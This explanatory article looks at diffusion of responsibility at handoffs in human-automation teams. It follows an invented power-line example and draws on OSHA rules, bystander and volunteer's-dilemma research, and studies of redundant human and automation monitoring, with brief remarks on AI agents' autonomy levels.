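# Diffusion of responsibility at handoffs in human-automation teams

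## How a hazard goes unchecked at a handoff

Diffusion of responsibility means that a party feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. It is especially harmful at a handoff, the transfer of a task, control or information from one party to another, whether human or machine. Each party may assume that another has already checked for a hazard or will check later, so nobody checks. Handoffs happen wherever work outlasts one person's shift or moves between specialists, as in hospitals, refineries, cockpits and control rooms, and they now also happen between people and software. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another, distinguish this failure from several others that also leave hazards unchecked but need different remedies.

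This section uses an invented example throughout. A day-shift technician at an electric utility opens a switch to cut the supply to a power line that needs repair. Her shift ends before the repair begins, so she writes "Line 4 isolated, ready for work" in the log and goes home, assuming that whoever works on the line will test it first. Her colleague on the evening shift reads the entry and assumes she has already tested it. He also finds the gate to the work area unlocked. An interlock, a device that blocks an action until a condition is met, keeps the gate locked unless the switch is open, so he takes the unlocked gate as a second confirmation. But the interlock senses only the position of the switch, not whether the line is live. The line is still live because a customer's generator at the far end is feeding current back into the network.

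The engineers who designed the interlock assumed the crew would measure the voltage. Everyone involved had a fair reason to leave the test to someone else, and no one took the voltage detector out of the truck.

A check is an act by which a party finds out for itself whether a hazard is present. An assurance is one party's statement that a hazard is absent, which the receiver may rely on without checking. The evening technician treated the log entry and the unlocked gate as assurances, but neither was based on a check. Opening the switch was not a check, because it changed the line without showing whether any voltage remained.

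American safety rules separate assurances from checks. For work on utility lines, OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, sets a fixed order of steps. One employee in charge asks the system operator, who runs the network from a control centre, to cut the supply. The employer must ensure that every known source is disconnected, disabled where the design allows, and tagged. The system operator then gives the employee in charge a "clearance", which is an assurance. The employer must still ensure that the crew checks the line with a voltage detector and then connects it to earth. Only then may anyone treat the line as dead. A line shut down by any other procedure counts as live, so if someone forgets a step, the crew still has a reason to stay away from it.

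A separate rule for ordinary workplaces, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), prohibits using an interlock as a substitute for locks and tags. It also requires a qualified person to test the parts that workers will be exposed to, and to check for stray voltage and backfeed in parts "presumed to be safe". Above 600 volts, the tester must check that the test equipment works immediately before and after using it. This is sensible because a broken detector can give the same reading as a dead line.

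Checks also go out of date. A line that tested dead at five o'clock may be live at six. OSHA's rule on servicing machinery, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, requires workers to keep verifying for as long as dangerous energy could build up again.

### Control, information and the duty to check

Definitions of a handoff usually combine several things. *The published literature on handoffs in hospitals* (Cohen and Hilligoss, 2010) describes episodes in which control of, or responsibility for, a patient passes between professionals who also exchange important information. The *Tool* for hospital handoffs from AHRQ, the American health agency, likewise includes the transfer of authority and responsibility along with information. Here it helps to separate control (the power to act on the line), information (what the receiver learns about the line) and the duty to check (the obligation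 to find out whether the line is live).

A handoff can transfer control, information or duty without the others. The evening technician received control, because he now had the keys and the switch, and he received some information. Nobody gave him the duty to test, and the day technician believed that she no longer had it. If a supervisor had instead told him to test the line but forgotten to mention the generator, he could have tested the wrong end of an open switch, because he had the duty to test but not the information he needed to do it properly.

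AHRQ's guidance closes the gap in the first case by keeping the person who hands over accountable until the receiver knows of the transfer and has accepted it, so at least one person always holds the duty. Sending a message is not enough. Under *shift handover*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), incoming staff should also cross-check the information as they take on the task. This is weaker than a check in the strict sense, since a person can cross-check a log against a colleague's memory without going to the line.

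In machine maintenance, personal locks make the transfer of responsibility visible. The State of Connecticut's *Shift or Personnel Changes* sets out a procedure in which the outgoing worker removes a personal lock under supervision and the incoming worker immediately fits another. The group then checks again that the machine is isolated. OSHA's machinery rule requires each lock to identify the employee who applied it, so anyone can see whose lock is in place.

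### Four failures, one live line

Suppose first that both technicians know the line needs a test and that nobody has recorded one. Each still feels less obliged to do it because the other could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in experiments on groups of bystanders. It differs slightly from the opening story, in which the evening technician had a false belief about what his colleague had done. In practice the two occur together, because a person who feels little duty to test has little reason to ask whether anyone else did. Diffusion happens only when there is someone or something else to rely on. If the evening technician had worked alone from start to finish, without a colleague or an interlock, he would not have had this reason to skip the test.

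Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate and the stakes call for. It can affect a person who works alone. Suppose the utility has put a voltage display in the control room, and the evening technician has accepted an assignment, by name, to watch it while the crew works. Because the display has been right for six years, he now looks at it every half hour, although the danger calls for a look every few minutes. Such rare glances at a reliable gauge would be reasonable if little depended on it. Controlled studies have measured complacency with automated aids. Something similar can happen with very simple equipment, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that warning tags "may evoke a false sense of security".

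In a third version, the technician is watching closely but is mistaken about the machine's mode. Many lines have a recloser, a breaker that trips on a fault and then closes again by itself, because most faults on overhead lines clear within moments. He believes the recloser is in manual, but it is in automatic, and some minutes after he has tested the line it closes and makes the line live. A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input, and mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode the machine is in or what that mode does. Watching more closely would not have helped him much, but a clearer indicator might have. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automated equipment generally comes from poor feedback to the people who must control the task, not from the amount of automation. The utility procedure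 goes further than feedback by preventing the machine from acting, which leaves less for the technician to misread. According to OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, the system operator disables reclosers and similar devices, switches remote-controlled equipment to local control and tags both before the crew begins.

In a miscommunication, somebody checks for the hazard, but the result is not passed on correctly. Suppose the day technician, who is clearly responsible for testing the line, correctly finds voltage and radios "Line 4 is not dead" across a noisy yard, but her colleague misses the "not". *Safety-critical communication*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists common forms of miscommunication: illegible handwriting, voice messages that nobody plays to the end, and so many alarms during an emergency that operators cannot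 take them in. If the colleague had repeated the message back, the technician could have corrected him. Repeating back would not help two technicians who had each left the test to the other, because they would have no result to repeat.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) notes that many accidents have followed communication failures at shift handover, and that most of these accidents involved planned maintenance. Its examples include the Sellafield nuclear site, which discharged highly radioactive liquor into the sea in 1983 after one shift failed to inform another, and the Piper Alpha oil platform, where the official inquiry found that a failure to pass on information at handover was one of many causes. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* adds the Grangemouth, Texas City and Buncefield accidents.

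The 2005 Texas City refinery explosion shows how communication failure and diffusion of responsibility can overlap. The US Chemical Safety Board, in a passage reproduced on the website Human Factors 101, found two critical miscommunications among operations staff on the day of the explosion. It also found that BP had no policy for effective shift communication and did not enforce a formal shift turnover, so nobody had a firm duty to give or demand information. An investigator who finds a blank space in a log cannot easily tell whether the writer forgot, thought the entry was another person's job, or passed the news on by word of mouth. Some accidents classed as communication failures may therefore be partly due to diffusion. Hospital evidence is similar. AHRQ reports that root-cause analyses have repeatedly found uncertainty over who is responsible, or when authority passes, behind serious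 medical errors. However, finding that an organisation assigned responsibility unclearly does not prove diffusion, which concerns how people respond to that uncertainty.

### Levels of automation and AI agents

How much a machine can contribute to any of these failures depends on what people have given it to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. Engineers divide this wide range into levels of automation, according to how far the machine acts without a person. At the lowest levels, it displays the voltage or recommends a switch to open. Higher up, it prepares the whole switching sequence and waits for approval, or proceeds unless someone objects in time. At the top, it acts by itself and may or may not inform anyone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework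 (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and that the car industry later adopted its own levels for automated driving. The most important warning for handoffs comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which says that automation changes what people do and does not merely reduce their work. A technician who once tested lines now supervises a machine that reports on them, and someone has to decide whether she is still responsible for the old test.

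From here on, "AI agent" means an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, with little human input between steps. The tools are other software it can operate, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or, at a utility, the switching system. There is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process. It also cites a user study in which some participants misunderstood when a human needed to take over, which is similar to the recloser problem.

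Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs consent in certain risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. They mainly argue that developers choose the level, and that even a very capable agent can be made to ask before every step. The approver role raises some concern about handoffs because, if the agent stops only for risks specified beforehand, a human will check those risks, but a hazard nobody listed, such as a generator, may have no human checker.

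Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a request can pass through several handoffs with no person involved. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), responsibility in such systems is spread across agents, tools, coordinating software and human supervisors, which makes it hard to tell who caused an outcome and who was supposed to oversee it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 participants judged a morally serious mistake by a pair with unclear joint responsibility. They assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in that role. These judgments concern blame after a mistake, so they don't prove that people teamed with AI will check more carefully beforehand. The evening technician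 could accept all the blame the next morning and still not have known the night before that the test was his.

### What a protocol must specify

A protocol, meaning an agreed procedure for a handoff, must specify enough to give every hazard a named checker. OSHA's power-line rule covers much of what is needed. It identifies the hazard (voltage on a particular section of line), the instrument, when in the sequence to test, and the status of the line if the test never happens. When the employee in charge hands the clearance to someone else, the system operator and the crew must be told, and the new holder becomes responsible. If several crews share a line, they must either work under a single employee in charge or each follow the procedure independently. A US shipyard rule, reproduced by FindLaw, takes the first approach when several groups service equipment at once, requiring the employer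 to designate a coordinator to oversee and approve the verification of isolation.

Even so, the power-line rule does not quite specify who must do the test. The employee in charge is responsible for the clearance and the employer must ensure that the test takes place, but OSHA's summary of the steps assigns the test to "field personnel", which in a crew of four could mean any of them. The machinery rule is more specific, since it requires the authorized employee to verify the isolation before starting work. Both rules also deal with a hazard that everyone knows about in advance and that a hand-held instrument can detect. A team cannot count on those conditions when it hands a long, loosely defined task to an AI agent.

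## Diffusion of responsibility among people

Responsibility has diffused when a person feels less obliged to deal with a hazard than they would if nobody else could act. Psychologists can't observe this feeling directly, so they infer it from whether people act and how quickly. The inference can be wrong, because people in groups also do less for other reasons.

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. People can do this when working with a machine as well as with other people. If two technicians inspect insulators together and each looks less carefully than she would by herself, both are loafing, but both have accepted the job and are doing it. Diffusion of responsibility concerns whether anyone accepts the job at all.

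Free riding means choosing to leave a task to others to avoid the burden of doing it. For example, a technician may want the line tested but stay in the truck because it is raining and his colleague will probably go. He may feel the duty in full and ignore it. A person whose sense of duty has diffused may fail to act without having weighed up anything.

In pluralistic ignorance, people misread one another. Two technicians smell burning and are privately worried, but each notices that the other looks calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. They do nothing because they no longer believe there is a hazard, whereas people affected by diffusion of responsibility may be quite sure that the hazard is real.

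Political theorists call it "the problem of many hands" when so many people have contributed to a harm in small ways that nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Investigators face this problem after the harm, whereas diffusion of responsibility affects the people present beforehand. The two are linked because someone who expects to share the blame with ten others has less to fear from doing nothing.

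### The seizure experiment

Experimental work on diffusion of responsibility grew out of a murder case. In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched the killing of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and that none had called the police. Later research, recounted in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story had already led two psychologists in New York to look for an explanation other than apathy.

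In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) predicted that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely or the slower any one of them will be to help. Each student participant sat alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter said that he would not be listening. A switching device turned on one microphone at a time, for about two minutes, so the participants could not interrupt or confer. All the other voices were recordings. One was of a man who admitted that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked, and fell silent 125 seconds after the turn began. An assistant was stationed at the end of the hall. The researchers timed how long the participant took to leave the room, and stopped waiting after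 six minutes.

The main variable was how many other people the participant believed were listening. Of the 13 participants who thought that they alone had heard the seizure, 85% went for help before the voice cut off. This fell to 62% of the 26 who believed there was one other listener, and 31% (four of 13) of those who believed there were four others. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Everyone who believed she was alone eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest groups ever did. The samples were small, and the difference in speed between participants with no other supposed listener and those with one was not statistically reliable.

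Because the intercom kept participants from seeing or hearing one another react, nobody could be reassured by someone else's calm, which rules out pluralistic ignorance. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises the sequence of steps towards helping that Latané and Darley proposed: a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that he or she is responsible for doing something. Pluralistic ignorance disrupts the second step, and diffusion of responsibility disrupts the third. Most of the participants had plainly reached the third step, since many exclaimed to themselves that the man was having a fit.

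Those who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants were still torn about whether to help when time ran out. Scores for alienation, authoritarianism and similar traits did not predict who helped. Participants in groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had made no difference to what they did. The response times show that it did. A technician who is asked by an investigator whether he was relying on his colleague may therefore answer honestly but be mistaken.

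The man having the seizure needed help from only one person. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the figures for the end of the fit, this gives 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the extra people almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance. The main disadvantage of the larger group was delay. At 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having already gone for help, while by the same calculation there was no chance that anyone in a group of five had.

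### What later studies changed

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, which they attribute to people recognising a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, becoming more aroused and so helping more. The Psychologist reported an earlier experiment led by Fischer in which participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with another apparent participant beside them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

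Diffusion can still occur in dangerous work, because danger seems to prevent it only when people can recognise the danger, and a live power line looks the same as a dead one. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers, which is encouraging for colleagues on a crew. But the effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were passive actors or present only virtually. A day-shift technician who has gone home and left only a log entry may be more like a virtual bystander than a colleague standing nearby.

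Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined 219 conflicts that municipal camera operators had recorded in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by pulling an aggressor away, standing between the parties or making calming gestures. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. The recordings had no sound, so the count leaves out anyone who only shouted.

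The study contradicts the popular belief that crowds stand and watch, but it does not refute the laboratory finding that individuals help less when others are present, which Philpot and colleagues say they did not test. On average, fewer than four of about sixteen bystanders stepped in, so the victim got help even though most bystanders did nothing that the coders counted. The bystanders could also see whether anyone else had acted, which people on either side of a shift change usually can't.

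Whether a group is more likely to help than a lone person depends on how willing people are to help when alone. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, reexamined data from Fischer's team and found 80 studies that allowed the comparison. A lone person was more likely to provide help in 32 of them, and a group was more likely to in the other 48. The advantage shifted from groups to lone people when about 80% of people would help alone. Below that rate, extra people make it more likely that the group includes someone willing. Above it, almost everybody is already willing, and extra people mainly give each person someone else to leave the task to.

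A laboratory experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Participants had ten euros each and could pay three to give five to a recipient who had nothing. One payment was enough. Campos-Mercade first identified the people who paid when the decision was theirs alone, then told them whether the others in their pool were mostly payers or mostly non-payers. In groups, the payers paid less often when the others were mostly payers. This is a concern for skilled trades, because a utility hopes that well over 80% of its technicians would test a line if they were alone, and each member of a crew with that reputation has good reason to expect someone else to do it.

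### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled the situation as a game and explicitly connected it with Darley and Latané's work. Suppose n technicians each know that a line needs a test, and one test is enough. If anybody tests, every technician receives a benefit b, and each one who tests loses a smaller amount c. If nobody tests, everyone gets nothing.

A technician who tests is certain of b − c. One who leaves it gets b if at least one of the others tests, and otherwise zero. If everybody were sure to test, each would prefer to leave it to the rest, and if nobody were going to test, each would prefer to do it. The only stable outcome in which all the technicians behave alike is for each to leave it with the same probability q, set so that the two options are equally good. (Game theorists call this a symmetric Nash equilibrium: nobody can gain by changing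 only their own behaviour.) The other n − 1 technicians all leave it with probability q^(n−1), so the two options are equal when

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)).

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that none of the n technicians tests is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If testing costs a quarter of what it is worth to each technician, c/b is 0.25 and the results are as follows.

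| Technicians | Chance that each leaves it | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

A test becomes less likely as the number of potential testers grows. Each technician is undecided about testing only if the chance that all the others leave the line untested is exactly c/b, or 25% here, however many others there are. The line goes untested only if she leaves it too, and she is more likely to do so in a larger group. The chance that nobody tests therefore rises towards 25% without reaching it. The technicians gain nothing by hoping someone else will test, because on average each ends up with b − c, the same as if she tested every time.

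The players in the volunteers' dilemma have no sense of duty. They knowingly free ride, yet they produce the pattern that psychologists attribute to diffusion. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, therefore calls the game a model of diffusion of responsibility. It models the outcome more than the state of mind. A study that finds people acting less in larger groups cannot by itself show whether they felt less responsible or were knowingly free riding.

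The result assumes that the technicians are equals with the same amount to gain and lose, so none of them is the obvious person to go. It also assumes that they cannot talk to one another, that no one has assigned the job, and that each decides without knowing what the others have done. This last condition can hold even at a shift change, when the day technician acts first. If her colleague cannot tell whether she tested, he is in the same position as if they were choosing at the same time.

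In this game, naming one person removes the problem. If a supervisor tells the whole crew that Ana will test the line, and the others leave it to her, Ana gets b − c by testing and nothing by not testing, so she tests. The others get b by leaving it to her and only b − c by duplicating her work, so they leave it. Nobody gains by departing from this arrangement, and the chance that nobody tests falls to zero. With three technicians and the same costs as before, the crew's total gain is 2.75b, compared with an average of 2.25b when each decides alone. The game has one such solution for each technician, but Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually cannot reach these solutions without coordination. The supervisor's announcement provides that coordination if everyone hears it, especially Ana. The game also assumes that a person who means to act always succeeds, but a real technician may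 forget or use a faulty detector.

People fit the model only in part. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the prediction. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices, since a few chance volunteers are enough in a large group. Campos-Mercade found much the same in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, where participants could choose when to help. Individuals in larger groups helped later and less often, yet the person in need got help sooner.

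The mismatch is greatest in big groups. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once for real money, in groups of three to about a hundred. All sixteen groups of 15 or more produced a volunteer. In groups of three, when volunteering cost half the benefit, 31% of people volunteered and 67% of the groups had a volunteer, close to the 29% and 65% that the formula gives. When it cost 80% of the benefit, only 41% of the groups of three had one. Handoffs typically involve two or three parties, so the high success rate of large groups may not apply to them.

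Group size doesn't always matter, though. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate a second batch, which would earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The presence of others still had some effect, since 68% agreed when the bonus depended only on their own work. Team size did have an effect in a further experiment, where the researchers made it clear that the extra work served no purpose beyond the money. People who think a task is worthwhile may treat doing it as a personal decision and pay less attention to how many others could do it.

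### When someone believes the check is done

The evening technician in the opening example read "Line 4 isolated, ready for work" and concluded that his colleague had tested the line. If the entry had been clearer, she had been known to be careful, and such entries had almost always been right, his belief would have been reasonable, though false. In that case, he may not have shed any responsibility, because a person who thinks a job is finished does not feel a duty to do it.

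From the start, Darley and Latané distinguished three reasons why a bystander might not help. The bystander might feel less responsible, expect less blame, or suppose that somebody was already dealing with the emergency and a second helper would only get in the way. They could not tell from their experiment which of these applied. But their participants had no log entry or other sign that help was coming. They knew only that there were other people, and the researchers described the thought that "somebody else must be doing something" as a way to rationalise inaction. When the experimenter came in, some participants asked whether anyone was taking care of the man, which suggests that they had not been at all sure.

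Whether this is diffusion therefore depends on why the technician believed the test had been done. If he had evidence about this particular test, such as a signed reading with a time beside it, he made a justified inference from a false premise. If he believed it only because someone else was in a position to test, the belief is a form of diffusion. One way to tell is to ask what he would have done had the log been blank. He was relying on the entry if he would have fetched the voltage detector, but only on there having been a day shift if he would have started work anyway, assuming that shift had done the test.

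There is also evidence that expecting others to act doesn't always weaken a person's own sense of duty. In a study by Hillenbrand and colleagues, workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more willing to volunteer themselves, contrary to the theory. The researchers suggest that people did not want to look selfish next to willing colleagues. People may also assume that others are like themselves. But these workers were guessing what teammates would do, whereas a technician who believes the test is already done has less reason to be embarrassed about not doing it.

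Even a well-founded belief may not be strong enough to act on. In the volunteer's dilemma, leaving the job to others is the better choice only if the chance that somebody else does it is greater than 1 − c/b. If c/b is 0.25, that means being more than 75% sure. But a voltage test takes a few minutes and a live line can kill, so a realistic ratio might be one in ten thousand, and the technician would need to be more than 99.99% sure. If one log entry in a thousand has no test behind it, he would be wrong to skip the test even though it is reasonable to believe the entry, because the expected harm from skipping it would be ten times the burden of doing it.

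At the same c/b ratio of one in ten thousand, two technicians in the volunteer's dilemma would both leave the test undone about once in a hundred million times. If crews miss such tests more often than that, calculated free riding is a poor explanation. Either they are much too confident that someone else has tested, or the presence of others makes them accept weaker evidence than they would alone. The second possibility makes diffusion and false belief hard to separate in practice, but they need different remedies. False belief calls for a better record, one that distinguishes "switch open" from "tested dead" and gives the time and the tester's name, while diffusion calls for assigning the test to someone.

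Assigning a task to one person can strengthen a colleague's false belief that it has been done. If the supervisor names the day technician as the tester and she forgets, the evening technician has more reason to think she did it. OSHA's power-line rule avoids this by requiring him to test even if he is certain that she already has, which means he sometimes repeats her work.

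## When a second checker, human or machine, adds less than expected

When the evening technician repeats his colleague's test, he may find a voltage she missed. Redundancy means using two or more checkers so that one catches what another misses. Engineers rely on it for pumps, valves and computers, where the benefit is fairly easy to calculate. The same calculation tends to overestimate the benefit when the checkers are people, because they may check differently when they know about each other.

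### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose one technician misses 10% of live lines and a second also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of the lines the first missed, so together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose each technician relaxes because the other is there, and each misses 20%. If their misses are still unrelated, together they miss 20% × 20% = 4%. That is four times as many as before, but still fewer than one careful technician would miss working alone.

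Two technicians can lose their advantage over one careful person if they tend to miss the same lines. Suppose the first technician misses 20% of live lines and the second misses 60% of those. Together they miss 20% × 60% = 12%, while one careful person would miss 10%. To beat that person, the second technician would have to catch more than half of what the first one missed.

Testing two technicians separately would not show that they tend to miss the same lines. Suppose each misses 20% overall, but the second misses 60% of the lines the first missed and only 10% of those the first caught. An employer who multiplied the two individual rates would expect the pair to miss 4%, but together they would miss 12%.

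Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes another checker's miss more likely. It often has ordinary causes, such as a faulty detector that two technicians share or an instructor who taught them both to test the wrong end of an open switch. Two AI models can also miss the same kinds of problems. Some hazards are harder to find than others, which creates dependence even between people who have never met.

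Swain and Guttmann (1983) quantified dependence in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the American nuclear regulator. In their method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two actions, based partly on how close together the actions are in time and place and whether the same or similar people perform them. N is the second person's miss rate when the two are independent. The last two columns assume that the first person also misses at rate N.

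| Dependence | Second person's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss, N = 10% | Both miss, N = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 20% |

The formula for high dependence is equivalent to a one in two chance that the second person is certain to repeat the miss. Otherwise, he checks independently. The chance of a certain repeat is one in seven for moderate dependence and one in twenty for low dependence. Under high dependence, then, even a second technician who never makes a mistake of his own will miss half of what the first one missed. A different detector might help him much more than further training, which would achieve little.

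These figures are rougher than they look. Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas by judgement rather than fitting them to data, and an analyst who picks "high" over "moderate" can nearly double the estimate. The formulas also adjust only the second person's miss rate, although the first person may relax too if she knows that somebody will check after her.

### When more checkers make things worse

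Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Every new guard is another insider who might help a thief. Guards may also shirk when they expect colleagues to cover for them, and managers who feel better protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) summarises a calculation of how shirking affects redundancy. If each additional person reduces individual reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but larger crews decline and eventually do worse. In a simple version, one guard misses 10% of intruders, and each extra guard raises everyone's miss rate by 15 percentage points. Two guards together then miss 6.3% of intruders, three miss 6.4%, four miss 9.2% and five miss 16.8%. The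 15% is an assumption, so this shows only that redundancy could backfire. The calculation also treats the guards' misses as independent, and any dependence would make the crews worse still.

Experiments can test whether people actually relax this much. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, proposed that a person's motivation depends on how reliable they believe the rest of the system is. If so, people may relax more with a reliable partner than with an unreliable one.

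### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested the idea in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated process at the same time. The automation reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it was going to do 144 times over about 48 minutes. Participants could cross-check each report by clicking to reveal two raw readings. Some were solely responsible for monitoring. Others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only the team's result would count.

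People working alone made an average of 112 full cross-checks, and people with a partner made 85, about a quarter fewer. Whether people worked alone or with a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation between individuals. The gap widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. If an occasion counted as checked when either partner had checked it, teams reached 125, which was not reliably better than one person alone. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a second checker. The automation also never failed, so the study measured checking and not the detection of faults.

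If two people had each checked independently at the solo rate, at least one of them would have checked on about 137 of the 144 occasions. People with partners checked less often, and at their rate two independent checkers would have covered about 119 occasions, slightly fewer than the teams did. This rough comparison suggests that the teams lost their advantage because each member checked less, not because both members skipped the same occasions.

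The participants with partners knew they were sharing responsibility. On a four-point scale, their median agreement that they were solely responsible for monitoring was 1.5, compared with 4 for those working alone. But the groups did not differ reliably in how motivated or liable they said they felt. As with Darley and Latané's bystanders, people's reports about themselves were a poor guide to their behavior.

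In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system alone, with a partner and only a team evaluation, or with a partner and the expectation of individual feedback. Those who expected only a team evaluation cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners performed no better than one person.

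If two people each find 25% fewer failures than they would alone, that loss can cancel the benefit of having a second person, even if their misses are independent. If someone working alone finds eight failures in nine, each person in the pair finds six in nine and misses a third. Both then miss a third of a third, or one in nine, the same share that one person working alone misses.

Participants who expected individual feedback checked and detected about as well as people working alone, and their teams did outperform individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found in a study of 46 people that announcing individual feedback reduced the loss. The effect of feedback suggests social loafing. If people had checked less merely because two checkers seemed enough, the promise of feedback should have made little difference.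 It also suggests an inexpensive remedy, which is to record who checked what and let each person know that the record exists. However, students who expect feedback at the end of one session may respond more strongly than employees who have received the same monthly report for years.

This can also happen when partners work one after the other. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), one person checked the quality of chemical products and passed them to another for a second check. As the second checkers saw that the first was almost never wrong, they gradually checked less, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. This arrangement is closer to a shift change, and the result supports Conte and Jacobs's point about reliable partners.

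Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it, or a commission error, in which the person follows wrong advice. In the aviation study *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared individuals with two-person crews and found no difference in either kind of error. As Cymek and colleagues point out, the study did not measure how often each person checked, so it cannot show whether crew members were loafing.

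*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) repeated the comparison with professional pilots. Crews were again no better protected than pilots flying alone, and neither training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify information had a measurable effect. The pilots' experience makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to bored students. However, the result may have little to do with loafing, because two pilots who see the same wrong message have the same reason to believe it. Their errors are then dependent, as they would be if both pilots relied on the same faulty detector.

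### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), replaced the first human inspector with an industrial robotic arm called Panda. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and for how long. Half the students received boards on which Panda had apparently already marked the defects. The others inspected unmarked boards while Panda worked separately. The researchers analysed data from 42 participants after excluding two.

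Panda's marks were perfect in the first three of four blocks but omitted five defects in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, while people working after Panda found 3.3. The effect size was moderate (r = 0.29). The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

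Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up by about the same amount, from 19 seconds an image to 11, so a supervisor timing the inspections would have found nothing wrong. The groups also gave similar ratings for effort and for how responsible they felt. The researchers suspect that people working after Panda still searched the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

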